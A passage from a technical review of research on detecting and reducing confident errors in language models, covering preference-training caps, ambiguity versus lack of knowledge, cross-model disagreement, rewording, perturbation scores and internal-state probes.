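The token that each model eventually output moved permanently into first place only in about the last 15 percent of the layers. In Mistral, the top two tokens had nearly equal scores until that point, and then the gap grew to more than four points. At a gap of four, the top token is about 55 times as probable as the second. The pattern was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

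The team takes this to mean that the model's internal state gives no early warning of a confident error, but another of their experiments suggests otherwise. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Mistral models to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones, and the classifiers already reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 halfway through the network. The state at that depth evidently contains information related to correctness that the logit lens doesn't show.

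The endings are also similar partly because the researchers included only answers with high final probability. The base model's few high-confidence errors formed late as well. The layer analysis therefore shows where a high-confidence answer forms, but it is not independent evidence that post-training caused it.

When models were confidently wrong on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among all possible tokens. On PopQA, which has more questions about obscure subjects, it typically ranked 16th for Qwen and 42nd for Mistral. When Qwen3 8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, with a probability of 0.99, the right answer, Regina, ranked second midway through the network but 14th near the end. It looks like the model had learned the right answer but favored a stronger association. If the right answer ranks low throughout the network, it is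 more likely that the model never learned it, though both kinds of error can produce ten identical samples.

### Defences at the time of answering

Huang and colleagues tried five ways to catch or correct high-confidence errors without retraining. They tested four post-trained models on equal numbers of high-confidence right and wrong answers, and counted an error as removed if the model corrected it or declined to answer. The table shows the results for two of the models. Each cell gives the share of errors removed, then the share of right answers kept.

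| Defence | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the question asked again) | 3.7%, 99.8% | 0.5%, 100% |
| Telling the model to admit doubt | 7.8%, 97.2% | 74.8%, 65.2% |
| Asking it to review its answer | 6.8%, 99.2% | 6.0%, 99.3% |
| Voting over five samples | 6.3%, 99.0% | 1.5%, 100% |
| Subtracting an earlier layer's token scores | 6.2%, 99.5% | 5.7%, 80.5% |
| Declining when entropy is high | 8.3%, 97.7% | 7.7%, 98.3% |

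When a defence had to keep at least 97 percent of the right answers, none of the five removed more than about 8 percent of the errors in any of the four models. The real effect is even smaller for Mistral, because asking again with no defence removed 3.7 percent of its errors.

This result depends heavily on the rule. Telling Qwen to admit doubt removed three quarters of its errors, and a looser entropy threshold removed 42 percent of Mistral's while keeping 83.5 percent of its right answers. But the test used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the main comparison, Mistral gave 4,133 right answers and 1,366 wrong ones at this level of confidence, so the looser threshold would remove about 570 errors and lose about 680 right answers. Some users would accept that trade, but it is far from a clean separation of right and wrong answers.

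Asking a model to check its own work can do much more harm. When asked to review its answers, the preference-tuned version of Tülu 3 withdrew 99.5 percent of the wrong ones, but also 98 percent of the right ones.

Supplying evidence worked better. When the researchers gave Mistral 7B passages or database entries containing the right answers to the questions it had confidently missed, it corrected more than half of its errors, after allowing for those that a change of format alone would fix. About a third of the answers stayed wrong with the evidence in the prompt, so missing information can't be the only cause of those errors.

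### A limit on preference training

The team's proposed remedy changes the training itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of preference tuning that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, let Δ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus how much it has raised that of the rejected one. DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

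and β is a constant. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart, even when the model has no knowledge that would justify a strong preference. The push does weaken quickly. When βΔ is 4, it is about one twenty-eighth as strong as at the start.

Huang and colleagues replace βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and a ceiling M:

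M = 3.8 × exp(−H / ln V)

Here H is the entropy of the starting model's first-token probabilities and V is the model's vocabulary size. Once βΔ passes the ceiling, the pair no longer affects training. The ceiling is lower when the starting model was less certain, so that training can't build as much confidence on questions where the model had little basis for an answer.

In practice, the adjustment for uncertainty is small. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and an average first-token entropy of about 0.9 nats on the test questions, which would lower the ceiling only from 3.8 to about 3.5. A pilot test on 2,000 questions suggests that having a ceiling matters more than adjusting it. Ordinary DPO left 153 high-confidence errors, compared with 142 with a fixed ceiling and 138 with an adjustable one.

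In the main result, Mistral 7B made 35 percent fewer high-confidence errors with the ceiling than with ordinary DPO (1,559 versus 2,409) after eight passes over the same 3,000 preference pairs. After one pass, the reduction was 2.4 percent. Most of the later difference arose because ordinary DPO lowered the model's accuracy from 47.6 percent after the first pass to 43.8 percent after the eighth, while accuracy with the ceiling stayed at 47.6 percent.

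The instruction-tuned model had 1,615 high-confidence errors before any of this training. After ten passes with the ceiling it had 1,480, which is 8 percent fewer but still more than ten times as many as the base model. On Qwen3 8B, ordinary DPO did not widen the gap between the top tokens, and the ceiling did not help. The method can stop prolonged preference training from adding confident errors, but it removes few of those that earlier training produced.

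## Why varied answers are not always a sign of doubt

Post-training can make a model repeat an answer that has little support. Conversely, a model's answers sometimes vary from sample to sample even on a subject where it is accurate. A system that treats this variation as doubt would withhold correct answers.

### Several good answers

A model asked to name a desert animal may answer "camel", "scorpion" and "fennec fox" in three samples, all correct. If a question has N equally good answers and the model divides its probability evenly among them, the entropy is ln N. That is 1.10 nats for three answers and 2.30 for ten, the highest entropy score that ten samples can produce.

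*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this effect with 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, another accepted any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and the third left out a detail needed to answer it. The study tested 16 uncertainty scores on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how well four of the scores worked for deciding which answers to withhold, averaged over the models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

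| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

On average, all 16 scores did worse when a question had several right answers, although a few improved slightly for two of the smaller models. The models were about equally accurate on both versions, so harder questions can't explain the drop.

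Code is an extreme case, as Kadavath and colleagues showed with their programming problems. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) also lists summaries and translations among the tasks with many valid outputs. For code, we can run the programs on the same inputs and group them by their results. Two sorting programs that use different methods then count as one answer, at least on the inputs tried.

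Faulty grouping can make answers look varied when they agree. If ten samples divide evenly between "1998" and "1 October 1998", and the grouping counts these as different answers, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for a model evenly split between two different years.

### The case for counting adequate answers

Semantic entropy is higher when a model's sampled answers differ more in meaning, and high entropy is used as a warning of possible error. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, argued that this works only where right answers can differ in wording but not in meaning. Their example is the question "What is a date?" A date can be a fruit, a day on the calendar or a romantic meeting, so a model could spread its answers evenly over these three meanings and be right every time. A model that spread its answers evenly over three nonsensical meanings would have the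 same entropy, and one that mostly repeated a single nonsensical answer would have low entropy and appear nearly certain.

One proposed score, PROBAR, is the share of sampled answers that a judge accepts under some plausible reading of the question. If the judge accepts eight out of ten answers, PROBAR is 0.8, no matter how many different meanings those eight have.

To test it, they drew ten samples per question from OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and used each score to predict whether the greedy answer was right. The questions included 246 about supplied passages, half of them ambiguous, and 1,070 ambiguous general-knowledge questions. PROBAR usually had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, though not for OPT 13B on the general-knowledge questions. For 50 of the passage questions, the researchers also grouped the samples by hand. Even with this grouping, semantic entropy did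 worse than PROBAR did with its automatic judge, so faulty grouping was not the main problem.

However, PROBAR adds a second model's judgement as well as interpreting the samples differently. The judge for the passage questions was Mistral NeMo, a newer model than OPT, and it could consult the passage. PROBAR also did better on the unambiguous questions, where several good answers are not the issue, so part of its advantage probably came from the judge recognising errors. The date example shows that answers can vary without being wrong, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

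### Questions that leave something out

The question "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?" has two defensible answers, because granite is the most common in continental crust and mafic rock in oceanic crust. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) studied questions like this by sampling ten answers to each at temperature 1. Errors became much more common as semantic entropy rose on unambiguous questions, but the error rate on ambiguous ones was similar whether entropy was low or high.

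They then gave an error predictor information about which questions were ambiguous. For Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, a set of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or not, the human labels raised the withholding score for semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.47. A classifier's estimates of ambiguity raised it to 0.51. The researchers suggest that the classifier did better because its graded probabilities are more useful than yes-or-no labels. But it may also have picked up signs of error unrelated to ambiguity, so the smaller gain is the safer estimate of what ambiguity contributes. Spread alone barely identified the ambiguous questions, with semantic entropy reaching an AUROC of 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B.

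An unclear question can also produce matching answers if the model settles on the same reading every time. In *Why Don't You Know?*, uncertainty scores were lower for underspecified questions than for ordinary questions that the models got wrong. The models almost never asked what the user meant, but the prompt discouraged this by limiting them to a short answer.

In the preregistered study *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a full version and a shortened version without its main subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 34 percent of the shortened questions and answered the rest. They asked for clarification more often when the prompt was less restrictive.

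Of the answers to the shortened questions, 52 percent were wrong, compared with 39 percent for the full questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the assumed subject or the missing context. Hedges such as "might" appeared in 27 percent of the wrong answers to the shortened questions and 22 percent of those to the full questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

An answer counted as wrong if it didn't match the key for the original question. A model that took the chief to be Sitting Bull and answered "Lakota" would be marked wrong, even though that answer is correct for Sitting Bull. The 52 percent therefore combines missing knowledge with wrong guesses about what the questioner meant. It also doesn't measure how much answers vary, because Sadi and colleagues took one answer per question at temperature zero and did not run their planned test of asking questions repeatedly.

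### Lack of knowledge and openness in the question

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric when the question itself has more than one reasonable answer. Better training would reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with a perfect model. Questions with a missing detail are hard to classify this way because the user can supply the detail, and Tomov and colleagues leave them out of their analysis.

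They write p* for the true distribution over right answers and p for the model's answer distribution. Total uncertainty is then the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

−Σ p* ln p = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and represents epistemic uncertainty.

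Suppose we ask a model to name one component of the fire triangle, and it answers "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" equally often. The spread is 1.10 nats. If all three answers are equally right, p equals p* and epistemic uncertainty is zero. Now suppose the model divides its answers equally among three dates, only one of which is right. The spread is again 1.10 nats, but H(p*) is zero and epistemic uncertainty is −ln(1/3), or 1.10 nats. No formula that uses only the model's answer distribution can distinguish these cases, because the distributions are identical. Tomov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every possible answer distribution.

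High entropy does indicate ignorance when a question has exactly one right answer. If the most likely answer has a probability of 0.4, the right answer can't have more, so epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because the most likely answer may be wrong. The proof shows only that confident errors must be uncommon in a model that performs well on average and often gives confident answers.

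Tomov and colleagues found that the spread of a model's answers was nearly useless for estimating epistemic uncertainty on questions with several correct answers. This result depends on how they estimated p*, the true distribution over answers. They based it on how often each answer appears in text alongside the subject of the question. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", Elsa gets 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but its epistemic uncertainty is infinite by this definition because it never answers "Anna". *Why Don't You Know?* accepted any valid answer, and semantic entropy kept much of its usefulness, with a score of 0.43.

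Semantic entropy can reflect epistemic uncertainty, as is usually assumed, although *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) claims that it captures only the aleatoric kind. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and since a person has only one birthday, the variation can't come from openness in the question. The paper's own results also count against its claim. On TriviaQA, where most questions have one right answer, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen3 8B and 0.75 for ERNIE 21B, while a measure of openness alone should have scored close to 0.5.

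Part of the conflict is over the meaning of "aleatoric uncertainty." Ma and colleagues define it as randomness in the generation process, which covers any difference between samples, even one caused by ignorance. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that low entropy doesn't rule out ignorance. On a set of Chinese factual questions, about 44 percent of Qwen3 8B's answers were wrong even when all its samples agreed.

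### Separating the knowable from the unknowable

If the answer distribution can't show whether a model lacks knowledge or the prompt allows many answers, other information is needed to tell them apart. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model to provide this information. They ran LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B on the same text and selected tokens about which the small model was uncertain. They labelled that uncertainty epistemic if the large model was nearly certain, and aleatoric if the large model was about as uncertain as the small one.

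They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the small model's internal states alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on Wikipedia articles and 0.79 on program code, which it had not seen in training. The small model's entropy reached only 0.54 on Wikipedia, partly because the test tokens were deliberately chosen from a narrow band of entropy. The test also left out tokens on which the large model was moderately certain, and including them reduced the probe's accuracy from about 85 to about 75 percent. These results are compatible with the proof by Tomov and colleagues because it covers only the answer distribution, not the internal states that produce it.

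A second method measures how readily a model copies a hint. In a blog post, Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate it with a model that gives "Norway" a probability of 0.4 as the location of Vänern. After reading a sentence that places the lake in Norway, the model might raise this to 0.9, because the question has only one right answer. Reading "Sweden has beautiful landscapes" should have less effect on how it completes "Sweden has beautiful", since many endings fit. On real text, this test had an AUROC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B but only about 0.54 for the Pythia models, which tend to repeat a hint whatever the question.

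If the large model also lacks a fact, the method mislabels the small model's missing knowledge as aleatoric uncertainty. The probes also work on single tokens, whereas semantic entropy compares whole answers.

### Variation at temperature zero

Some variation comes from rounding in the computer rather than sampling, as in the temperature-zero runs by Thinking Machines. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which argues against making models deterministic, gives the example of a recipe that "calls for sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a small rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Changes of hardware, software or model version can have the same effect.

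Variation at temperature zero is a poor measure of doubt. A model that gives two dates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 is unsure, but rounding is very unlikely to reverse their ranking, so its greedy answers will match. A recipe may vary between runs if "eggs" and "butter" are almost equally likely to come next, even though either ingredient would do. At temperature 1, moving a thousandth of the probability from "eggs" to "butter" would hardly change the spread of answers.

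Rounding can still affect test results. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy differed by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs of the same tests. Final answers tend to be more stable than the text around them, so comparing only the final answers removes some of this variation.

### Checks on a varied set of answers

The most direct check is to make the question more specific and sample again. Suppose ten answers to the rock question split evenly between granite and mafic rock, which gives an entropy of 0.69. We can ask about continental and oceanic crust separately. If the samples for each version agree, the original wording caused the variation. If they still differ, the model may be unsure, or the question may still have several good answers.

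Some systems try to detect unclear questions automatically. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) traces ambiguity to particular parts of a question, which could show a user what to clarify. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) uses a probe to flag ambiguous medical questions so the system can ask for clarification before answering. Such detectors will miss some unclear questions. The classifier that Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained had an AUROC of only about 0.7 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

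When we can't make the question more specific, we can judge each answer separately. Ilia and Aziz suggest that when entropy is high, a high PROBAR may indicate an open question that the model handles well, while a low PROBAR may indicate that the model is ignorant. The table extends their suggestion to samples that agree.

| | Judge accepts most samples | Judge rejects most samples |
|---|---|---|
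| Samples scatter | Probably several good answers | Probably ignorance |
| Samples agree | Probably a right answer | Possibly a confident error |

This is only as good as the judge, which may accept a wrong answer if it shares the model's mistaken belief.

For a question with a short, fixed set of right answers, we can also ask for the whole set in every sample. A model that has learned the fire triangle should list heat, fuel and oxygen each time, though perhaps in a different order. If the items change between samples, the variety in its single answers probably did not come only from sampling among answers it had learned.

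## Finding confident errors when the samples agree

Suppose one model dates the first Tour de France to 1903 in every sample and another always answers 1904. Only the first is right, but neither model's answers vary, so both have the same sampling variance.

This is true of every measure of spread, because each depends only on the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_K of the possible answers and not on which answer has which probability. For any reordering π of the answers,

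S(p₁, …, p_K) = S(p_π(1), …, p_π(K))

A score based only on how often each answer appears among the samples is the same for a unanimous right answer and a unanimous wrong one. If the samples agree on every question in a set, all the right answers tie with all the wrong ones, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever formula is used for the score. Drawing more samples helps only if at least one of them gives a different answer.

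Token probabilities can help slightly when all the samples agree. A model can give the same answer in all ten samples whether that answer has a probability of 0.90 or 0.99, and right answers tend to have higher probabilities. But token probability was only slightly better than chance at detecting the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

A better detector has to use a signal that depends on the answer's content. Researchers have looked for such a signal in other models, reworded questions, the effects of small disturbances, and the model's internal states.

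### Comparing with other models

Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, which suggested to Tan and colleagues that a second model could expose many of them. An ordinary probe computes an error score from the internal state of the model that wrote the answer. Their cross-model probe adds a second score. The team fed the question and the finished answer into another model, the verifier, and trained a separate probe on the verifier's internal state. The final score is a weighted average of the two:

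score = (1 − λ) × (original model's probe) + λ × (verifier's probe)

They chose the weight λ that worked best on validation data. On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different sets. It helped in all eight combinations of model and question set.

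Some of the gain may come from the verifier having more factual knowledge. The next table shows four verifiers for Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions. The model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on these answers.

| Verifier | Best weight λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
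| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With the 72B verifier, the best weight was 1, so the original model's probe added nothing. The 3B verifiers are better evidence that a different model adds new information, because they improved the score even though their own probes were slightly worse than the original model's. A verifier from another family scored about 0.01 higher than one of similar size from the same family, but that difference is too small to rely on from one question set.

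The cross-model probe requires internal states and a set of graded answers for training. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used only the text of the answers. They calculated three quantities:

- self-disagreement = 1 − the average similarity among the target model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity between the target's answers and other models' answers
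- between-model disagreement = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

Suppose the target model answers 1904 every time, and similarity is 1 for matching years and 0 otherwise. Self-disagreement is then 0. If one of four other models also answers 1904 and three answer 1903, the average similarity is 0.25 and total uncertainty is 0.75. If the target had answered 1903 every time, total uncertainty would have been 0.25. The paper presents total uncertainty as the sum of the other two quantities, but self-disagreement cancels out of that sum, leaving only how much the target's answers differ from those of the other models.

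The team tested this on five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, and ten tasks that included trivia, translation and summaries. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from the target alone. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on every task, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require combining several documents. On a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

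These figures cover all errors. To examine confident errors, Hamidieh and colleagues took the 5 percent of answers with the lowest self-disagreement. Within this group, between-model disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The researchers point out that some earlier methods compare models only when a model's own answers vary, and so skip the questions where the comparison is most informative.

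Models that are too similar will repeat each other's errors. In the MIT EECS article *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that taking models from different companies worked better than more complex ways of choosing them.

Disagreement between models is also a poor sign of error when a question has several good answers, and it was least useful on news summaries, which can be written in many correct ways. Models may also agree on a wrong answer because they share a common misconception. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around such misconceptions, withholding the fifth of answers with the highest total uncertainty left 73 percent of the rest correct, while withholding the fifth with the most self-disagreement left 75 percent correct. But total uncertainty did better when averaged over all cut-offs, so this is only weak evidence that models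 share some of those misconceptions.

### Errors that models share

How much a second opinion is worth depends on how often models make the same mistakes. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, compared seven models, ranging from Mistral 7B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 555 four-option questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.285. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent models:

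7 / (1 + 6 × 0.285) ≈ 2.58

This correlation understates how useful the models are for detecting errors. At least one of the seven models was right on 99.8 percent of the questions, so nearly every time a model was wrong, another gave a different answer. It also counts two models as failing together when they choose different wrong options, even though that disagreement would be visible too.

Acting on the disagreement is harder. Mistral 7B was wrong on about 37 percent of the questions, so flagging every disagreement would flag more than a third of them. The most common answer was right only 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the best single model, because several weak models can outvote a strong one. When Nee and colleagues weighted each model's vote by its accuracy on other questions, the winning answer was right 96.2 percent of the time.

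A second model also helps more the more often it is right where the first is wrong. Suppose it correctly answers 80 percent of the questions on which the first makes a confident error, and repeats the same wrong answer on two thirds of the rest. In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same option two thirds of the time when both were wrong. Comparing the two models would then miss about 13 percent of the confident errors. If the second model were right on only 30 percent of those questions, the comparison would miss about 47 percent. A second model therefore helps least on hard questions, where unanimous answers are also most often wrong.

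Other models can be just as unhelpful on easier material when a definition is missing. DeepSeek and GPT-6 Astra got many of the same questions wrong when Wu and Xiao withheld the definitions.

### Rewording the question

Asking the same model the question in different words takes fewer resources. Suppose a model always answers 1904 to one wording and 1903 to another. The entropy is zero for each wording, but 0.69 when equal numbers of samples from both are pooled.

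Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested how best to divide a fixed number of samples among different wordings of a question. They paraphrased a thousand trivia questions and gave them to GPT-3.5. With six samples of a single wording, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76. One sample from each of six wordings gave 0.80, the same as twelve samples of one wording. Dividing twelve samples among four wordings raised the AUROC to 0.83. On Natural Questions, the set of web searches, the gains were only about 0.02.

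Rewording helped mainly after post-training. When uncertainty was measured by how much twelve sampled answers varied in meaning, rewording raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.79 to 0.84 for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. Cox and colleagues also measured the share of variation that came from differences between wordings rather than between samples of one wording. With two wordings and six samples of each, this share was 38 percent for the chat model and 34 percent for the base model. Chance alone would produce about 17 percent, so both models were sensitive to wording.

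These results come from older models and cover all wrong answers, not only unanimous ones, so they don't show how many unanimous errors rewording exposes. The relabelling argument also applies to the pooled samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer to every wording, the pool looks just like one from a model that is always right. Such errors can be common, as in the finance test by Zhang and colleagues, where 58 percent of errors were consistent across all four versions of the question.

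Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used rewording to sort errors rather than to detect them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions under up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. When the original answer was wrong, they put the question into one of three classes:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one of the variants produced the right answer.
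- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variant produced the right answer, but in at least one the model said it was unsure.
- **Confabulation:** every variant produced a wrong answer with no expression of doubt.

With ten paraphrases, 62 percent of the errors were semantic illusions, 36 percent were confabulations and 2 percent were expressed uncertainty. When the team added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 percent. The models could evidently express doubt about many of their most persistent errors, but rarely did unless invited. But a single admission of doubt was enough to move a question out of the confabulation class, so the drop doesn't mean that the models usually admitted doubt.

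The rule for semantic illusions is just as easy to meet. If a model has a 2 percent chance of giving the right answer on each try, 150 independent tries will produce it at least once about 95 percent of the time. More variants can only move errors out of the confabulation class, so Kim and colleagues treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on the number of questions for which the model can't reach the right answer. They found that the labels stabilized at about ten paraphrases, when their chance-corrected agreement with the labels from all 30 reached about 0.8.

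Someone without an answer key can't use this sorting to detect errors. If nine wordings of a question produce 1904 and one produces 1903, the researchers can label the error a semantic illusion because they know that 1903 is right, but a user sees only that the model nearly always answers 1904.

Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulation" differently from Kim and colleagues. For Farquhar and colleagues, a confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Semantic entropy is designed to detect such answers. For Kim and colleagues, a confabulation is an error that no tested variant corrects, which includes many of the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses. A model can confabulate in both senses, for example by giving a different wrong birthday each time and never the right one.

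### Disturbing the input

A model's response to changes much finer than a paraphrase might also distinguish facts from errors. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) starts from the idea that a model meets a true fact in many contexts during training, and that many of its parameters therefore come to support the answer. Fewer parameters would support a memorised error. Repeated samples can be identical in both cases, but a disturbance should disrupt the error more.

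Their score, EPGS (embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity), takes four steps:

1. Generate one answer at low temperature and find the name or other entity in it, such as "Christopher Nolan".
2. Calculate the gradient g, a list of how strongly each parameter in the model's last block of layers affects the probability of that name.
3. Add random noise to the embeddings, the numbers that represent the question inside the model, and calculate a second gradient g′ for the same name.
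4. Multiply the length of the first gradient by the change in direction between the two:

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

The score is close to zero if the first gradient is short or the noise hardly changes its direction. Llama 3 8B answered "Oracle" instead of Ceefax when asked for the world's first teletext service, and that answer scored 87.3. Its correct answer to a question about how many constituency members the Scottish Parliament has scored 3.8.

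The length of the gradient shrinks towards zero as a token's probability approaches 1, so an answer with probability 0.99 will usually score lower than one with probability 0.8. Some of the method's success may therefore come from ordinary confidence rather than from the effect of the noise.

To test the method on confident errors, Liew and colleagues drew five samples per question at temperature 1 and kept only the questions with highly consistent answers, whether right or wrong. This is a fairer test of spread than comparing repeated errors with all right answers, where only the errors would be selected for low spread. The table shows the AUROCs.

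| Model and question set | EPGS | Semantic entropy | Best of all other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

EPGS came first in all six tests, but its lead was large only on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Semantic entropy should score about 0.5 when all the samples agree. It scored 0.58 to 0.71, which suggests that some samples disagreed and that the tests probably included errors that were only fairly consistent.

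The results also depend on the grading method. In a broader test that included all errors, EPGS had the highest AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and question set when the team graded answers by similarity of meaning, but in only six when they graded by shared words.

The explanation for why the method works is less certain than the scores. The theory concerns small disturbances, but the default noise was 8 to 47 times as large as the embeddings. Noise a hundred times smaller worked about as well on trivia and better on the other two datasets. For Llama 2 7B on SQuAD, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 depending on the amount of noise, a wider variation than the under 2 percent stated in the paper. A separate check on 50 facts and 50 confident errors supports the theory. A direct measure of how sharply the loss curves around the model's parameters was 2.5 times as large for the errors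 and closely tracked the EPGS score.

The team acknowledges that EPGS may wrongly flag rare facts as errors, because a model may have memorised them from only a few sources. EPGS reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.70 on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, even though widely repeated falsehoods should be easy to miss because they would have broad support in the training data.

### Are confident errors really more fragile?

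Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, looked for a difference in internal stability between confident errors and confident correct answers, and found no clear sign of one. The study took 80 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4.1 mini had answered with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, half of them correctly and half wrongly. Okutomi then gave the questions to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, added noise to the embeddings and measured how far each model's internal state moved, relative to the size of the noise.

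In Llama 3.1 8B, the average movement was 17.1 for the questions GPT-4.1 mini had got wrong and 16.8 for those it had got right. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was 4.51 for both. With 40 questions in each group, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. If the scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, the margins of error allow an AUROC of up to about 0.65, which is still below the 0.70 to 0.78 that Liew and colleagues reported.

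The two studies measure different things, though. Liew and colleagues tested each model on its own right and wrong answers. Okutomi sorted the questions by GPT-4.1 mini's answers, and the open models may have answered many of them differently. A model may not be fragile on a question that misleads another model. Okutomi's groups also relied on the confidence stated in a single answer, without checking that the answer would recur. EPGS measures how noise affects the gradient for a particular answer, while Okutomi measured movement in the internal state before the model answered.

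The null result is therefore weak evidence against EPGS, but it does count against the broader assumption that any measure of sensitivity will detect a confident error. Asking the models to look for missing evidence before answering reduced the average movement in Llama 3.1 8B from 17.0 to 10.2, a far larger change than the difference between the two groups. Researchers could settle the question by calculating both measures on each open model's own unanimous answers.

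### Training probes on internal states

Once trained, probes need no noise or extra samples. The relabelling argument doesn't apply to probes, because a model's internal state depends on the content of the answer. Huang and colleagues' probes could partly separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones midway through the network.

It is hard to know what a probe has learned. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on self-consistent errors from one question set, the probes did worse on the other set. For the 12B Mistral model on trivia, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.69. A probe may partly learn which topics or types of question a model gets wrong, which is useful only while the questions stay similar. Training a probe also requires many confident errors that someone has already identified.

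Kim and colleagues found that internal signals were better suited to persistent errors than signals from the answer's wording were. They compared groups of existing detection methods. The four methods that used internal states flagged confabulations more often than semantic illusions. Methods that looked for verbal signs of doubt were worst at flagging confabulations, as expected, because confabulations are defined by the absence of those signs. But each group contained only a few methods, which also differed in other ways.

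A probe can also be very accurate at detecting something other than whether the answer is right. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026, *The Knowing-Saying Gap*) had models work through multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. Probes distinguished altered problems from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model versions, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, but were near chance at predicting which altered problems would end in a wrong answer.

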